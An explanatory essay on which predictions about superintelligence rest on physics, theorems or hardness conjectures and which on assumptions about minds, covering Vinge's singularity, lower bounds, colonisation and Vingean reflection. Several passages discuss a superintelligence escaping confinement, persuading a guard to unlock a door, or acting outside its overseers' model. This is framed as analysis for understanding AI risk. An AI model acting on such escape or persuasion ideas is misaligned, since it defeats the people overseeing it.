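# Which Predictions about Far Smarter Systems Rest on Physics and Complexity rather than Psychology

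## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a system far better than any person or human organisation at nearly every cognitive task. Scientists and novelists have made predictions about such systems for decades, many with great confidence, but the support for these predictions varies widely. Three examples are that no AI will ever send a signal faster than light, that no AI will break a given cipher (such as one that protects a bank's payments), and that a superintelligence will be kind to people.

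The first rests on physics. Under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Experiments have found no such signal, and the argument does not depend on the sender's intelligence. The second rests on the unproven mathematical assumption that undoing the cipher without its key would take impossibly long. It also ignores the possibility that someone steals the key, which is "outside the model", meaning that the mathematical assumptions do not cover it. The third rests on a guess about what the system would value.

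### Vinge's wall

One objection threatens all three at once. A lesser mind cannot model a greater one, it runs, so the lesser mind's predictions about the greater are worthless. The best-known source of this modelling objection is Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer who died in March 2024. (Vinge's law, that you cannot predict exactly what someone smarter than you will do, is a narrower claim.)

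Vinge first met the problem as a writer. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with surgically raised intelligence and a radio link to a vast database. The magazine *Analog* published it in 1966. He thought the important sequel would be about the first human with amplified intelligence, but when he tried to sell such a story to the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell refused it: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Some forty years later, Vinge said that straightforward extrapolation had left him "precipitated over an abyss", as recorded in the obituary *a tribute to vernor vinge* (2024).

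Vernor Vinge named the idea "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982. In a Lightspeed interview titled *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled a comparison he liked to use. A time traveller could bring Mark Twain into the present and explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. The word "singularity" occurred to him as a parallel with black holes, from which outsiders can get only a few types of information. The parallel allows more knowledge than it is usually thought to, since an astronomer outside a black hole can still measure its mass and spin.

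In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) said that writers of "hard" science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable, and soon. He was describing a professional difficulty. A novelist has to supply motives, conversation and daily life, and Campbell was probably right that nobody could supply them for a mind far above the author's. But nobody needs those details to work out whether such a mind could travel faster than light. Vinge himself made predictions about such minds in the same essay. He argued that no confinement would hold a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers, and that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably consist of many competent parts.

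### The exchange of 1998

The first sustained argument over what could be known beyond the wall took place five years later. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered each of them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the discussion in 2013 under the names of Brin, Broderick and colleagues.

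The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that people had conflated several claims: that progress would become very steep, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could know what came next. He called the last "a very strong claim" because it means such knowledge is impossible, rather than just limited. He thought that including it in the definition of the singularity had created a "mental block". He also argued that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well, since no present action would have foreseeable effects. Bostrom made some predictions himself, including expansion into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and some economically rational behaviour if several independent agents competed.

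Michael Nielsen, a physicist, began by asking what "predictable" means. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but an informed observer could give it a high probability. Nielsen treated prediction as assigning different probabilities to different futures, which can include ruling some out altogether. He proposed using physics and complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, to find futures that can be ruled out. One of his examples was the 1982 discovery that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, but the limit had gone unnoticed for half a century. Another example was a computational problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which he said no classical or quantum computer could solve efficiently.

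Nielsen admitted that limits of this sort were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social and political institutions. This is a real weakness of his method, because ruling out what physics and mathematics forbid may still leave open nearly everything people care about.

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, suspected that none of the complex lessons of human history would carry over, with the possible exception of "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected even these exceptions. He argued that our expectations about the world ultimately come from evolution, large-scale physics and game theory, and that none of these would survive. His case against game theory consisted mostly of asking whether superintelligent agents would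 have conflicting goals, whether resources would be limited, and whether there would be more than one agent at all. These are fair questions, because a result about bargaining doesn't apply to a world with only one agent. But they only test whether the rules apply to a given case and don't show that the rules are false.

Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher minds at least in a general way. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He restated his own position as the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had once toyed with the idea that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and measure its success. He now agreed that Nielsen's examples showed some clear goals are unattainable. The restated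 claim is compatible with every exclusion on Nielsen's list. For example, the future could be much harder to understand than the past even if faster-than-light signals remain impossible.

### Five kinds of premise

The participants reached for different sorts of support without sorting them. Five kinds cover nearly everything that people offer for a prediction about superintelligence.

- A law of nature is a regularity that physicists have tested wherever they could, such as the light-speed limit or the conservation of energy. It applies to every physical system. New physics might overturn it, but a cleverer use of the old physics will not.
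- A theorem is a statement that someone has proved from stated assumptions. No amount of intelligence gets round it while the assumptions hold, so the weak point of a prediction built on a theorem is the fit between those assumptions and the world.
- A hardness conjecture is an unproved statement that no method can solve some problem quickly. Its main support is a record of failure by able people. That record counts for less when the prediction concerns a far better mathematician than any of them.
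- A result about idealised rational agents is a theorem about agents that meet certain conditions, such as consistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each trade up. Three trades later he holds the drink he started with and has lost three pennies. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but whether a real system resembles an ideal agent is a further premise.
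- An assumption about minds is a premise about what a system wants, values, feels or finds interesting.

A prediction can move from one kind to another as people learn more. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." If a superintelligence expected to meet something stronger, the rule might give it a reason to be kind to us. Vinge liked the idea but conceded that its game-theoretic payoff is hard to articulate. For now, the prediction of kindness rests on an assumption about minds. If someone worked out the payoff, the prediction would rest instead on a result about rational agents, together with the premise that the system resembled one.

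### Bits, running times and lower bounds

Several of these premises come from the theory of computation, so a few terms need defining. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose one player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 and another tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. Each answer supplies at most one bit. Twenty answers can form 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 different patterns, enough to give every number its own. The second player can find the number within twenty questions by asking each time whether it is in the lower half of the remaining range.

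Nineteen yes-or-no questions allow only 524,288 patterns of answers, so some numbers must share a pattern, and the questioner cannot always tell them apart. This is a lower bound, a proof that every method needs at least a certain amount of some resource. It holds for every possible player, whatever their psychology, which makes it an "all-agents result". Even a superintelligence needs twenty questions to be sure of the answer. The headroom is the distance between a bound and what people already achieve. Here it is zero, because a child who knows the halving trick also needs only twenty questions. The bound does not cover information gained in other ways, such as by reading the other player's face.

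An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and its running time is the number of steps it takes, which computer scientists study as a function of the size of the input. A host with 100 possible guests who checks every pair for an old quarrel has 4,950 pairs to look at. A host who compares every possible guest list has 2<sup>100</sup> lists to look at, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that examined a billion billion lists a second would need about 40,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster would need 40 years, but adding ten more guests would bring the time back to roughly 40,000. Faster hardware helps very little with growth of this kind, though a better algorithm might help a great deal, if one exists.

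The question of whether fast algorithms exist for a huge family of problems is known as P versus NP. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which some algorithm can check a proposed solution within a limit of that kind. An example is deciding whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 add up to exactly 120. Checking the proposal 23 + 31 + 66 takes a moment, but finding it may mean trying many of the 64 possible selections, and each extra number on the list doubles that count. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

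Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, according to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026), which describes a public attempt by a fleet of AI agents to settle the question. After about twenty hours the agents had 457 machine-checked lemmas, or intermediate results, but in Maier's judgement they were no closer to an answer. Three theorems known as barriers show that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle the question. A proof that P and NP differ would break no cipher, and a proof that they are equal would break ciphers only if it led to an algorithm fast enough to run. The warning in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) that a solution by AI would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk could therefore apply only to a proof that they are equal.

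Lower bounds on running time are much harder to prove than the bound in the guessing game, because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm. AI systems have begun to prove some. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the complexity theorist Henry Yuen (2026) describes a batch of OpenAI results that included new lower bounds for circuits, the networks of logic gates from which computers are built. Another result concerned how hard it is to find even roughly the nearest point in a many-dimensional grid, and it removed the need for one kind of unproved conjecture.

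Conjectures are easily mistaken for theorems here, and Nielsen's own example contains that mistake. The problem in the example, Succinct Circuit Value, is to find the output of an enormous circuit given only a short description of it. A theorem from the 1960s implies that the problem lies outside P. But in 1998 nobody had proved that a quantum computer, or even an ordinary computer with access to random coin tosses, could not solve it quickly. Those parts of the claim were hardness conjectures, however likely they seemed.

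The last distinction is between the worst case, which is the hardest input of a given size, and the typical case. One common way to sort a list takes the first item, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and then sorts each group the same way. On a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons. On a million items that are already in order, it makes about 500 billion, because every division leaves one group empty. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for the hardest problems in NP fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare in practice. A safe cipher must resist attack on almost every key that people actually use, so even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that any particular cipher is safe.

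## Taking a prediction apart to find what it rests on

People tend to defend a prediction about superintelligence by citing its strongest premise, but the prediction can fail because of any of its other premises. You can find the premise that matters most by taking seven steps in order.

1. Restate the claim exactly. Say which systems it covers, what task they face and by when, and whether they "cannot" do it or "will not".
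2. List every premise, including those that seem too obvious to mention. It helps to imagine someone who accepts the whole list and still denies the conclusion, because the reason they give is a missing premise.
3. Remove each premise in turn and check whether the claim still follows. Sometimes two premises back each other up, so that the claim fails only if both go. Test those as a pair.
4. Grade the remaining premises by the five kinds (law of nature, theorem, hardness conjecture, result about idealised agents, assumption about minds). Then name the deciding premise, which is the least secure one without which the prediction fails.
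5. Estimate the headroom under any bound in the argument.
6. Apply the modelling objection, by asking whether the deciding premise depends on a model of the system's mind.
7. Write a verdict with its conditions attached, such as "if the cipher's assumption holds and nobody steals the key, the message stays secret".

The first step needs particular care when a prediction uses the word "impossible". In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities across the board, is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human mind and nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that they had shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, and not a logical one. Restated exactly, their claim is about today's mathematics,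 so we can infer little from it about a superintelligence that might invent more.

The fourth step sets an upper limit on how much confidence an argument can give, and the true figure is usually lower. If a prediction needs four independent premises, each 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent.

### A wave of colonisation

In 1998, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation, expanding at a substantial fraction of light speed. He gave no date or exact speed. A checkable version is that within a million years of its creation, a superintelligence will have sent self-copying probes in every direction, and the region they settle will grow at half the speed of light or faster.

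| Premise | Does the claim follow without it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing travels faster than light | Yes | Law of nature |
| Someone can build probes that cross space at half the speed of light, stop and copy themselves | No | Engineering estimate |
| The superintelligence wants to expand, and to do it fast | Only if selection does the same job | Assumption about minds |
| Expanders come to outnumber everyone else | Only if the wish does the same job | Selection argument |

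The claim doesn't depend on the light-speed limit, since without the limit a superintelligence could still spread at half the speed of light. The limit instead supports the prediction that no wave will ever travel faster than light, which requires no premise about engineering or motives.

The claim that someone could build the probes is an engineering estimate, which applies known laws of nature to machines that nobody has built, and it doesn't quite fit any of the five kinds. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) made a detailed estimate in *Eternity in six hours*. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task that people can perform. Because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, they thought 30 grams a reasonable mass for a machine that lands on an asteroid and copies itself. A swarm of solar collectors,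 built from the planet Mercury in about 31 years, would power fixed launchers, so each probe would carry fuel only for braking. A 35-tonne probe with a nuclear fission rocket could stop from half the speed of light. With about half an hour's energy, the swarm could launch two of these probes at each of 116 million galaxies. The six hours in the title refer to a fusion-powered version that travels at 80 per cent of light speed.

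Armstrong and Sandberg named rocket efficiency and dust as their most vulnerable assumptions. By their equation, halving the fission rocket's efficiency raises the mass of each probe from about 31 tonnes to about 9,600, but the launches would still take less than a week of the swarm's output. Replacing the 30-gram machine with one of 500 tonnes, their upper estimate, increases the original half-hour of output to 938 years, which is still short compared with the billions of years the longest flights would last.

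Dust and gas are harder to dismiss. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, notes that nobody has run dust-impact experiments even at 5 to 10 per cent of light speed. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) finds that the thin gas between the stars would hardly slow a fast probe but would heat its front surface enough to make heat the main constraint on large craft. The estimate is plausible on the whole, but it depends on conditions that no machine has yet encountered.

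### The wish to expand, and a substitute for it

Armstrong and Sandberg set motives aside until they had designed the probes. They then argued that an advanced civilisation would contain many groups, and that a single group that wanted to settle the universe or escape the others could launch the probes on its own. They also argued that rulers who wanted to prevent escapes might have to send "police probes" everywhere first. The first argument is stronger, because rulers able to patrol distant galaxies could probably patrol their own launch sites.

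Bostrom's version has less support from variety, because he wrote of a single superintelligent entity. He thought it could have almost any goal, even turning the universe into as many park benches as possible. Other galaxies would be useful for that goal but may not be for keeping one city tidy. Some writers argue that nearly any goal favours gathering resources. If they are right, this difference between goals matters less.

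People who think about AI and space disagree about the wish to expand. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports Sergey Popov's proposal that civilisations guided by rational AI may find large-scale expansion unattractive if its main motives are prestige and romance. Ivliev thinks expansion would be rational, as a way to observe other systems and keep backup copies of life and knowledge. But his example is a 10-kilogram probe moving at one per cent of light speed, which would cross the galaxy's disc in about ten million years. A patient sender could accept that wait, so someone can agree that civilisations would want to expand and still reject Bostrom's speed. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) models the two separately, with one number for the fraction of civilisations that expand and another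 for how fast they do it.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to predict how space colonists would behave without guessing what most of them would want. Suppose there are 1,000 colonies, and only one of them founds new colonies that share its taste for founding more. If its line doubles every generation, it numbers 1,024 after ten generations and outnumbers the other 999. The fastest travellers also reach empty stars first, so Hanson concluded that colonists at the leading edge must travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

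The arithmetic is sound, but the argument also requires that the colonies' values vary or change, that the colonies are free to act on them, that nobody can enforce ownership of unclaimed stars, and that the process runs for long enough. With a single superintelligence whose goals are fixed, there is no variation for selection to act on, and Bostrom suspected that there might be no competing agents. According to Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. *Biting Evolution Bullets*, a post on his blog, allows that a strong and lasting central government might prevent the necessary variety.

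Armstrong and Sandberg point out that their design also weakens the selection argument. Their probes fly straight to distant galaxies, so in the extreme case only two rounds of colonisation separate the founders from their last descendants, which is enough for one expander to become four if the number doubles each round.

Selection can also favour the opposite trait. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who reasoned that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so those that last long enough to colonise the galaxy are the least likely to want an empire. Which trait selection favours depends on what kills civilisations, which nobody knows.

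The deciding premise in both versions is therefore an assumption about minds. For a single superintelligence, the premise is that the system wants to spread quickly. For many agents, it is the weaker one that at least one of them wants to spread quickly and the others fail to stop it.

Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, moves at 17 kilometres a second, and light is about 17,600 times faster. Bailer-Jones calculates that a probe would need 8.5 per cent of light speed to reach the nearest star in 50 years, and considers such a mission well beyond present capabilities. A superintelligence could build craft a thousand times faster than Voyager 1 and still fall short of the speed in the restated claim by a factor of nearly nine. Both that outcome and no expansion at all are compatible with the light-speed limit.

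### Four common mistakes

A physical limit shows what a superintelligence cannot exceed, so a prediction that it will reach the limit needs a further premise about how it would get there. Some people leave that premise out and treat the limit as a forecast. *Torqued Accelerator using Radiation from the Sun (TARS) for Interstellar Payloads* (Kipping and Lampo, 2025) describes a device that sunlight spins up over weeks or months until it flings a phone-sized payload out of the solar system. The method has no theoretical speed limit, but practical designs grow exponentially in size as the target speed rises, which makes speeds close to light's implausible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on superintelligence that run from the speed of light to the incompleteness of logic, and notes that it is hard to tell from them whether such a system could cure ageing.

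Predictions about ordinary cases often rest on theorems about the hardest ones. Nobody knows a fast method that finds the shortest route through every possible set of addresses, but a delivery company only needs a good route through today's. Genewein and colleagues note that limits from complexity theory are often worst-case bounds that approximate solutions stay far below in practice. A reader can catch the mistake by checking whether the theorem contains a word such as "every" or "always" that the prediction leaves out.

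Predictions usually pick up a hidden premise about goals when they move from what a system could do to what it will do. One test is to imagine an equally capable system that wants something else, and see whether the prediction still follows. Predictions of restraint fail this test as often as predictions of conquest. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who expected the galaxy to fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations" because only those that gave up material growth would survive. A civilisation that kept its appetite for growth and managed it well would be a counterexample, so his prediction depends on a premise that excludes it.

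The fourth mistake is to present an engineering trend as a law. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10, giving a factor of ten billion over ten years. They warn that the trends may not continue. Spending alone contributes a factor of about 9,500 over the decade, and investors could decide to end that growth. One way to tell a trend from a law is to ask what else would have to change if it failed. A levelling off in chip spending would disrupt some business plans but leave physics intact, whereas a failure of energy conservation would require revising physics.

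### Sorting by premise and sorting by proof

In a 2021 survey of impossibility results in AI, Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy sorted theorems into five groups by mechanism of proof: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. An indistinguishability result, for example, shows that a system cannot tell apart two situations that call for different responses. A trade-off result shows that a system cannot fully have two desirable properties at once.

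Sorting results by mechanism helps someone who wants to prove a new result or get around an old one, because knowing the mechanism can help them find a remedy. With another sensor, a system may be able to distinguish two situations that used to look alike, and a designer facing a trade-off can choose which property to give up.

Sorting results by mechanism is less useful than sorting them by premise for deciding how far to trust a prediction, because results with the same mechanism can differ in how secure they are. A proof may show outright that a problem takes too long to solve, or show it only on the assumption that P and NP differ. Both are intractability results, but a prediction built on the second depends on an unproven hardness conjecture. Sorting by premise also covers claims about what a system will do, such as Bostrom's, which a survey of what is impossible leaves out.

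Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems were too specific to apply widely, or had implicit assumptions that limited their use. They also concluded that the results in their deduction group rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. That supports the prediction that nobody will ever be able to guarantee a superintelligence's safety completely. Predicting that nobody can make one safe enough to use requires a further premise about how much risk is too much.

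## Testing a prediction against the objection that weaker minds cannot model stronger ones

The modelling objection is partly right, so anyone checking a prediction needs a way to tell whether it applies. The correct part is Vinge's law, and the clearest argument for it comes from chess. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, concludes that the program's designers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that played better than they did.

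In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned the same idea into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

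The proof applies only to someone who can predict every decision exactly. A beginner can often predict that Deep Blue will recapture when its queen is taken, without being a grandmaster. The proof also doesn't account for time. With a copy of the program and enough paper, a clerk who isn't a strong player could work out Deep Blue's next move by hand. The program examined about 200 million positions a second, so a clerk who examined one a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

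Yampolskiy accepts that prediction can still do better than chance. He also notes that the developers of game-playing programs could not predict each move, but knew the programs would try to win.

### What the theorems prove

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that a machine allowed n<sup>3</sup> steps on an input of length n can solve some problems that no machine limited to n<sup>2</sup> steps can solve.

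The proof constructs a contrarian program that takes as input the text of another program, n characters long. The contrarian runs that program for n<sup>2</sup> steps, with the program's own text as input. If the program outputs yes, the contrarian outputs no. Otherwise, it outputs yes. Suppose a predictor could forecast the contrarian's output on any input within n<sup>2</sup> steps. When the contrarian is given the predictor's text, it runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of the forecast, so the forecast is wrong. Simulating another program takes some extra time, but for long enough texts the contrarian's total running time stays below n<sup>3</sup> steps. For a text of 1,000 characters, the predictor has a million steps and the contrarian has a billion.

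The contrarian is fast but not at all clever, and anyone with n<sup>4</sup> steps could predict it by running it. The theorem guarantees only that the predictor fails on some inputs. To use it against forecasts of superintelligence, we would have to assume that the system knows our forecasting method, has time to run it and has a reason to defy it. A system that reads a forecast of its next chess move can make a different move, but it cannot defy a forecast that it will never send a signal faster than light.

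In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg measured predictors by their complexity instead of their speed. Each predictor reads an endless string of 0s and 1s, guessing each digit before seeing it, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that writes it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

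Legg allowed predictors unlimited time and memory, and proved that for each one there is a string on which every guess is wrong. Each digit of that string is the opposite of what the predictor guesses. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit is wrong about every digit of 101010..., a pattern most children could continue.

A program that writes the defeating string consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip each guess, so it is barely longer than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every string up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. Similar results hold when running time counts too, since flipping a digit is quick. For each predictor that gives probabilities, there is also some string that it predicts only about as accurately as a coin toss would.

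This is close to the modelling objection, with complexity in place of intelligence, but the result concerns predictors that can learn *every* string. Legg also proved that a very simple predictor can learn some strings of any complexity. For example, if a string consists of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 gets about half of the first million bits wrong and every later bit right.

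Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, found a limit that does not depend on computing power. He considered any device that can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, whether by observing, calculating or remembering. He proved that if two such devices can be set up independently of each other, at least one of them cannot predict the other.

The proof supposes that two machines, A and B, each finish by showing yes or no. If A can predict B, someone can set A so that it always shows the same answer as B. If B can predict A, someone can set B so that it always shows the opposite of A. With both settings in place, A would have to show the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. The proof holds even for hypothetical machines that could solve problems no computer can.

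Wolpert's theorem does not determine which of the two devices fails, and it applies to both a superintelligence and a person. Wolpert adds that such limits often do not matter in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any one question, some possible device answers it.

These theorems are poor support for the view that we can know nothing about greater minds, because each theorem is itself knowledge about such minds. For example, no superintelligence that runs on a computer will be able to learn every string that a computer can write.

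A more troubling version of the objection concerns ideas that people cannot have. Wolpert (2022) gives the example of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that cannot conceive of a question. He distinguishes limits that we can describe and prove from concepts that we cannot imagine, and suggests that our AI successors may have such concepts. He also asks whether human mathematics is deeply limited because people formulate it in human language. A valid proof would remain valid even if we lacked some concept, but a system with that concept might be able to do something that the proof's assumptions do not cover.

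### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vinge's law is about actions, but people often care more about results. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, you can give each 5 per cent. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

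Suppose you are a good player, and in each position you assign a total probability of 5 per cent to Deep Blue making a move that looks like a fatal blunder, in case one is better than it looks. If you are right that these moves are blunders, RandomBlue makes one about every twenty turns, and its chance of getting through 40 moves without any is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13 per cent. Deep Blue makes one only if its search has rated it above all the other moves, so when it does, you have probably overlooked something. A surprising move should therefore lower your estimate of your chances against Deep Blue, though it would raise it against RandomBlue.

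The difference exists only because you cannot follow every line of play to its end. If you could, you would assign a probability of 100 per cent to Deep Blue's move, and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

Predicting that Deep Blue will win requires a very simple model of it, namely that it plays to win and plays better than you do. Its goal matters as much as its skill. If a programmer had reversed one sign in the code, so that the program searched for its worst move, the same skill would have made it lose reliably. The rules of chess also help with the prediction, because they fix what counts as winning and which moves are possible.

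### Reasoning about whatever a successor does

An AI system that designs a more intelligent successor would face the modelling problem itself, since it would have to decide whether to trust something whose actions it could not foresee. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced work on this by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who called such reasoning "Vingean reflection". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

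The standard theory of rational choice doesn't help much here. It describes an agent that picks the option with the best expected results and is assumed to know everything that follows logically from its knowledge. Such an agent could read the successor's code and know at once what the successor would do, so the problem of predicting the successor would not arise.

Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs. Such an agent tries to prove a general statement about its successor, such as "whatever the successor does, it will first have proved that the action is safe", rather than identify the successor's next action. The entry *Vingean reflection* gives the rule that an agent should talk about its successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers", which are logical terms such as "every" and "some". An employer follows a similar rule when she requires two signatures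 on every cheque above £1,000. She cannot predict what her accountant will buy, but she knows two people will have agreed to any large purchase.

The difficulty comes when the agent tries to conclude that an action is safe because its successor has proved it safe. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to trust its own system. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if such a system could prove all its own proofs trustworthy, it could prove anything, including falsehoods. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the Löbian obstacle and describes an opposite failure, the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its future self without reason may put off a task because it expects to do it tomorrow. If it reasons the same way every day, it never does the task.

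The existing results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real systems would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Still, a human forecaster doesn't need to solve these problems to use statements that hold whatever the system does. The employer needs to know how her firm handles cheques to make her statement, while the lower bound in the number-guessing game requires no knowledge of the player.

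### Can people understand any mind?

Some writers reject the modelling objection more completely because they doubt that any mind is beyond human understanding. Hanson argued in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, not because we are too far above them on a single scale of intelligence. He added that people have general language and a developed science of minds, and that groups already manage systems too complex for any one member. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and regards people as universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone can explain and can use tools to make up for limited speed and memory.

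In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern responds to a related argument from computer science, that a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation a computer can, and so could think anything an AI could think. Gwern replies that nobody has unlimited paper or time. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed or ever will. Even if one did, the understanding would be in the notebooks and not in the ant. Gwern also asks how the ant would have learned to use them well.

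Someone who read 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day would read about four billion words in 60 years. If a full explanation of a superintelligence's plan ran to 40 billion words, ten people could divide the reading, as Hanson's argument suggests. But none of them would have read the whole explanation, which is close to Gwern's point about the notebooks.

Gwern is right that a task can be possible in principle and still be out of reach, but a forecast rarely requires fully explaining anyone's mind. For example, someone who knows nothing about a bank's strategy can still work out that it cannot pay out more money than it can obtain.

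### A test in two parts

We can judge how far the modelling objection weakens a prediction by asking two questions. The first is whether the prediction holds for every strategy, in which case nobody needs to model the system's mind. The second is whether the system could do something that the prediction's assumptions left out.

| Prediction | Does it hold for every strategy? | How might a system act outside the model? |
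|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure of finding a number up to a million with nineteen yes-or-no questions | Yes, because there are too few patterns of answers | By reading the other player's face |
| No chemical reaction will turn lead into gold | Yes, because chemical reactions do not change one element into another | By using nuclear physics |
| Nobody will talk the guard into unlocking the door | No, because nobody has a complete list of persuasive arguments | By getting out without the guard's help |

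A prediction that holds for every strategy also holds for strategies that no human has thought of. Other predictions can still be good, such as the forecast that Deep Blue would win, but the modelling objection weakens them to the extent that they depend on details of the system's mind.

It is harder to rule out that a system will act outside our model of it, so the objection still holds here. We would need a complete list of the system's options, which a weaker mind would struggle to write. Yampolskiy discusses this problem using MIRI's term, "cognitive uncontainability". In its strong form, the system knows facts we don't and uses them to find strategies we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. He quotes the comparison that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, although humans lived in both. A tenth-century builder might have correctly worked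 out that no ladder could reach the top of his wall and still have had no defence against a helicopter.

Such surprises do not always require greater intelligence. A program that is less capable than people overall can find a strategy nobody expected by searching among options that people handle badly. People have also used methods that their own models did not cover. For example, physicists have turned lead into gold in particle accelerators, in amounts too small to see. This did not refute the prediction about chemical reactions.

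How much a smarter system could surprise us depends on the subject. Human psychology is complicated, and past discoveries of ways to influence people have often been surprising, so a prediction that a guard will resist every argument is weak. A prediction based on a law of nature is much stronger, because only new physics could get around it. We cannot exclude new physics, since earlier generations held mistaken beliefs about nature.

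Yampolskiy also cites weak evidence against faster-than-light travel from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. If such travel were possible, they could have reached us more easily, and their absence would be even harder to explain.

### The ice cube in hot water

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another reply to the modelling objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They separate "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls", where "we know where almost all paths lead". Their introduction, quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, gives two examples of easy calls. If you buy a lottery ticket, you will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will win. An ice cube dropped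 into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate the path of each molecule.

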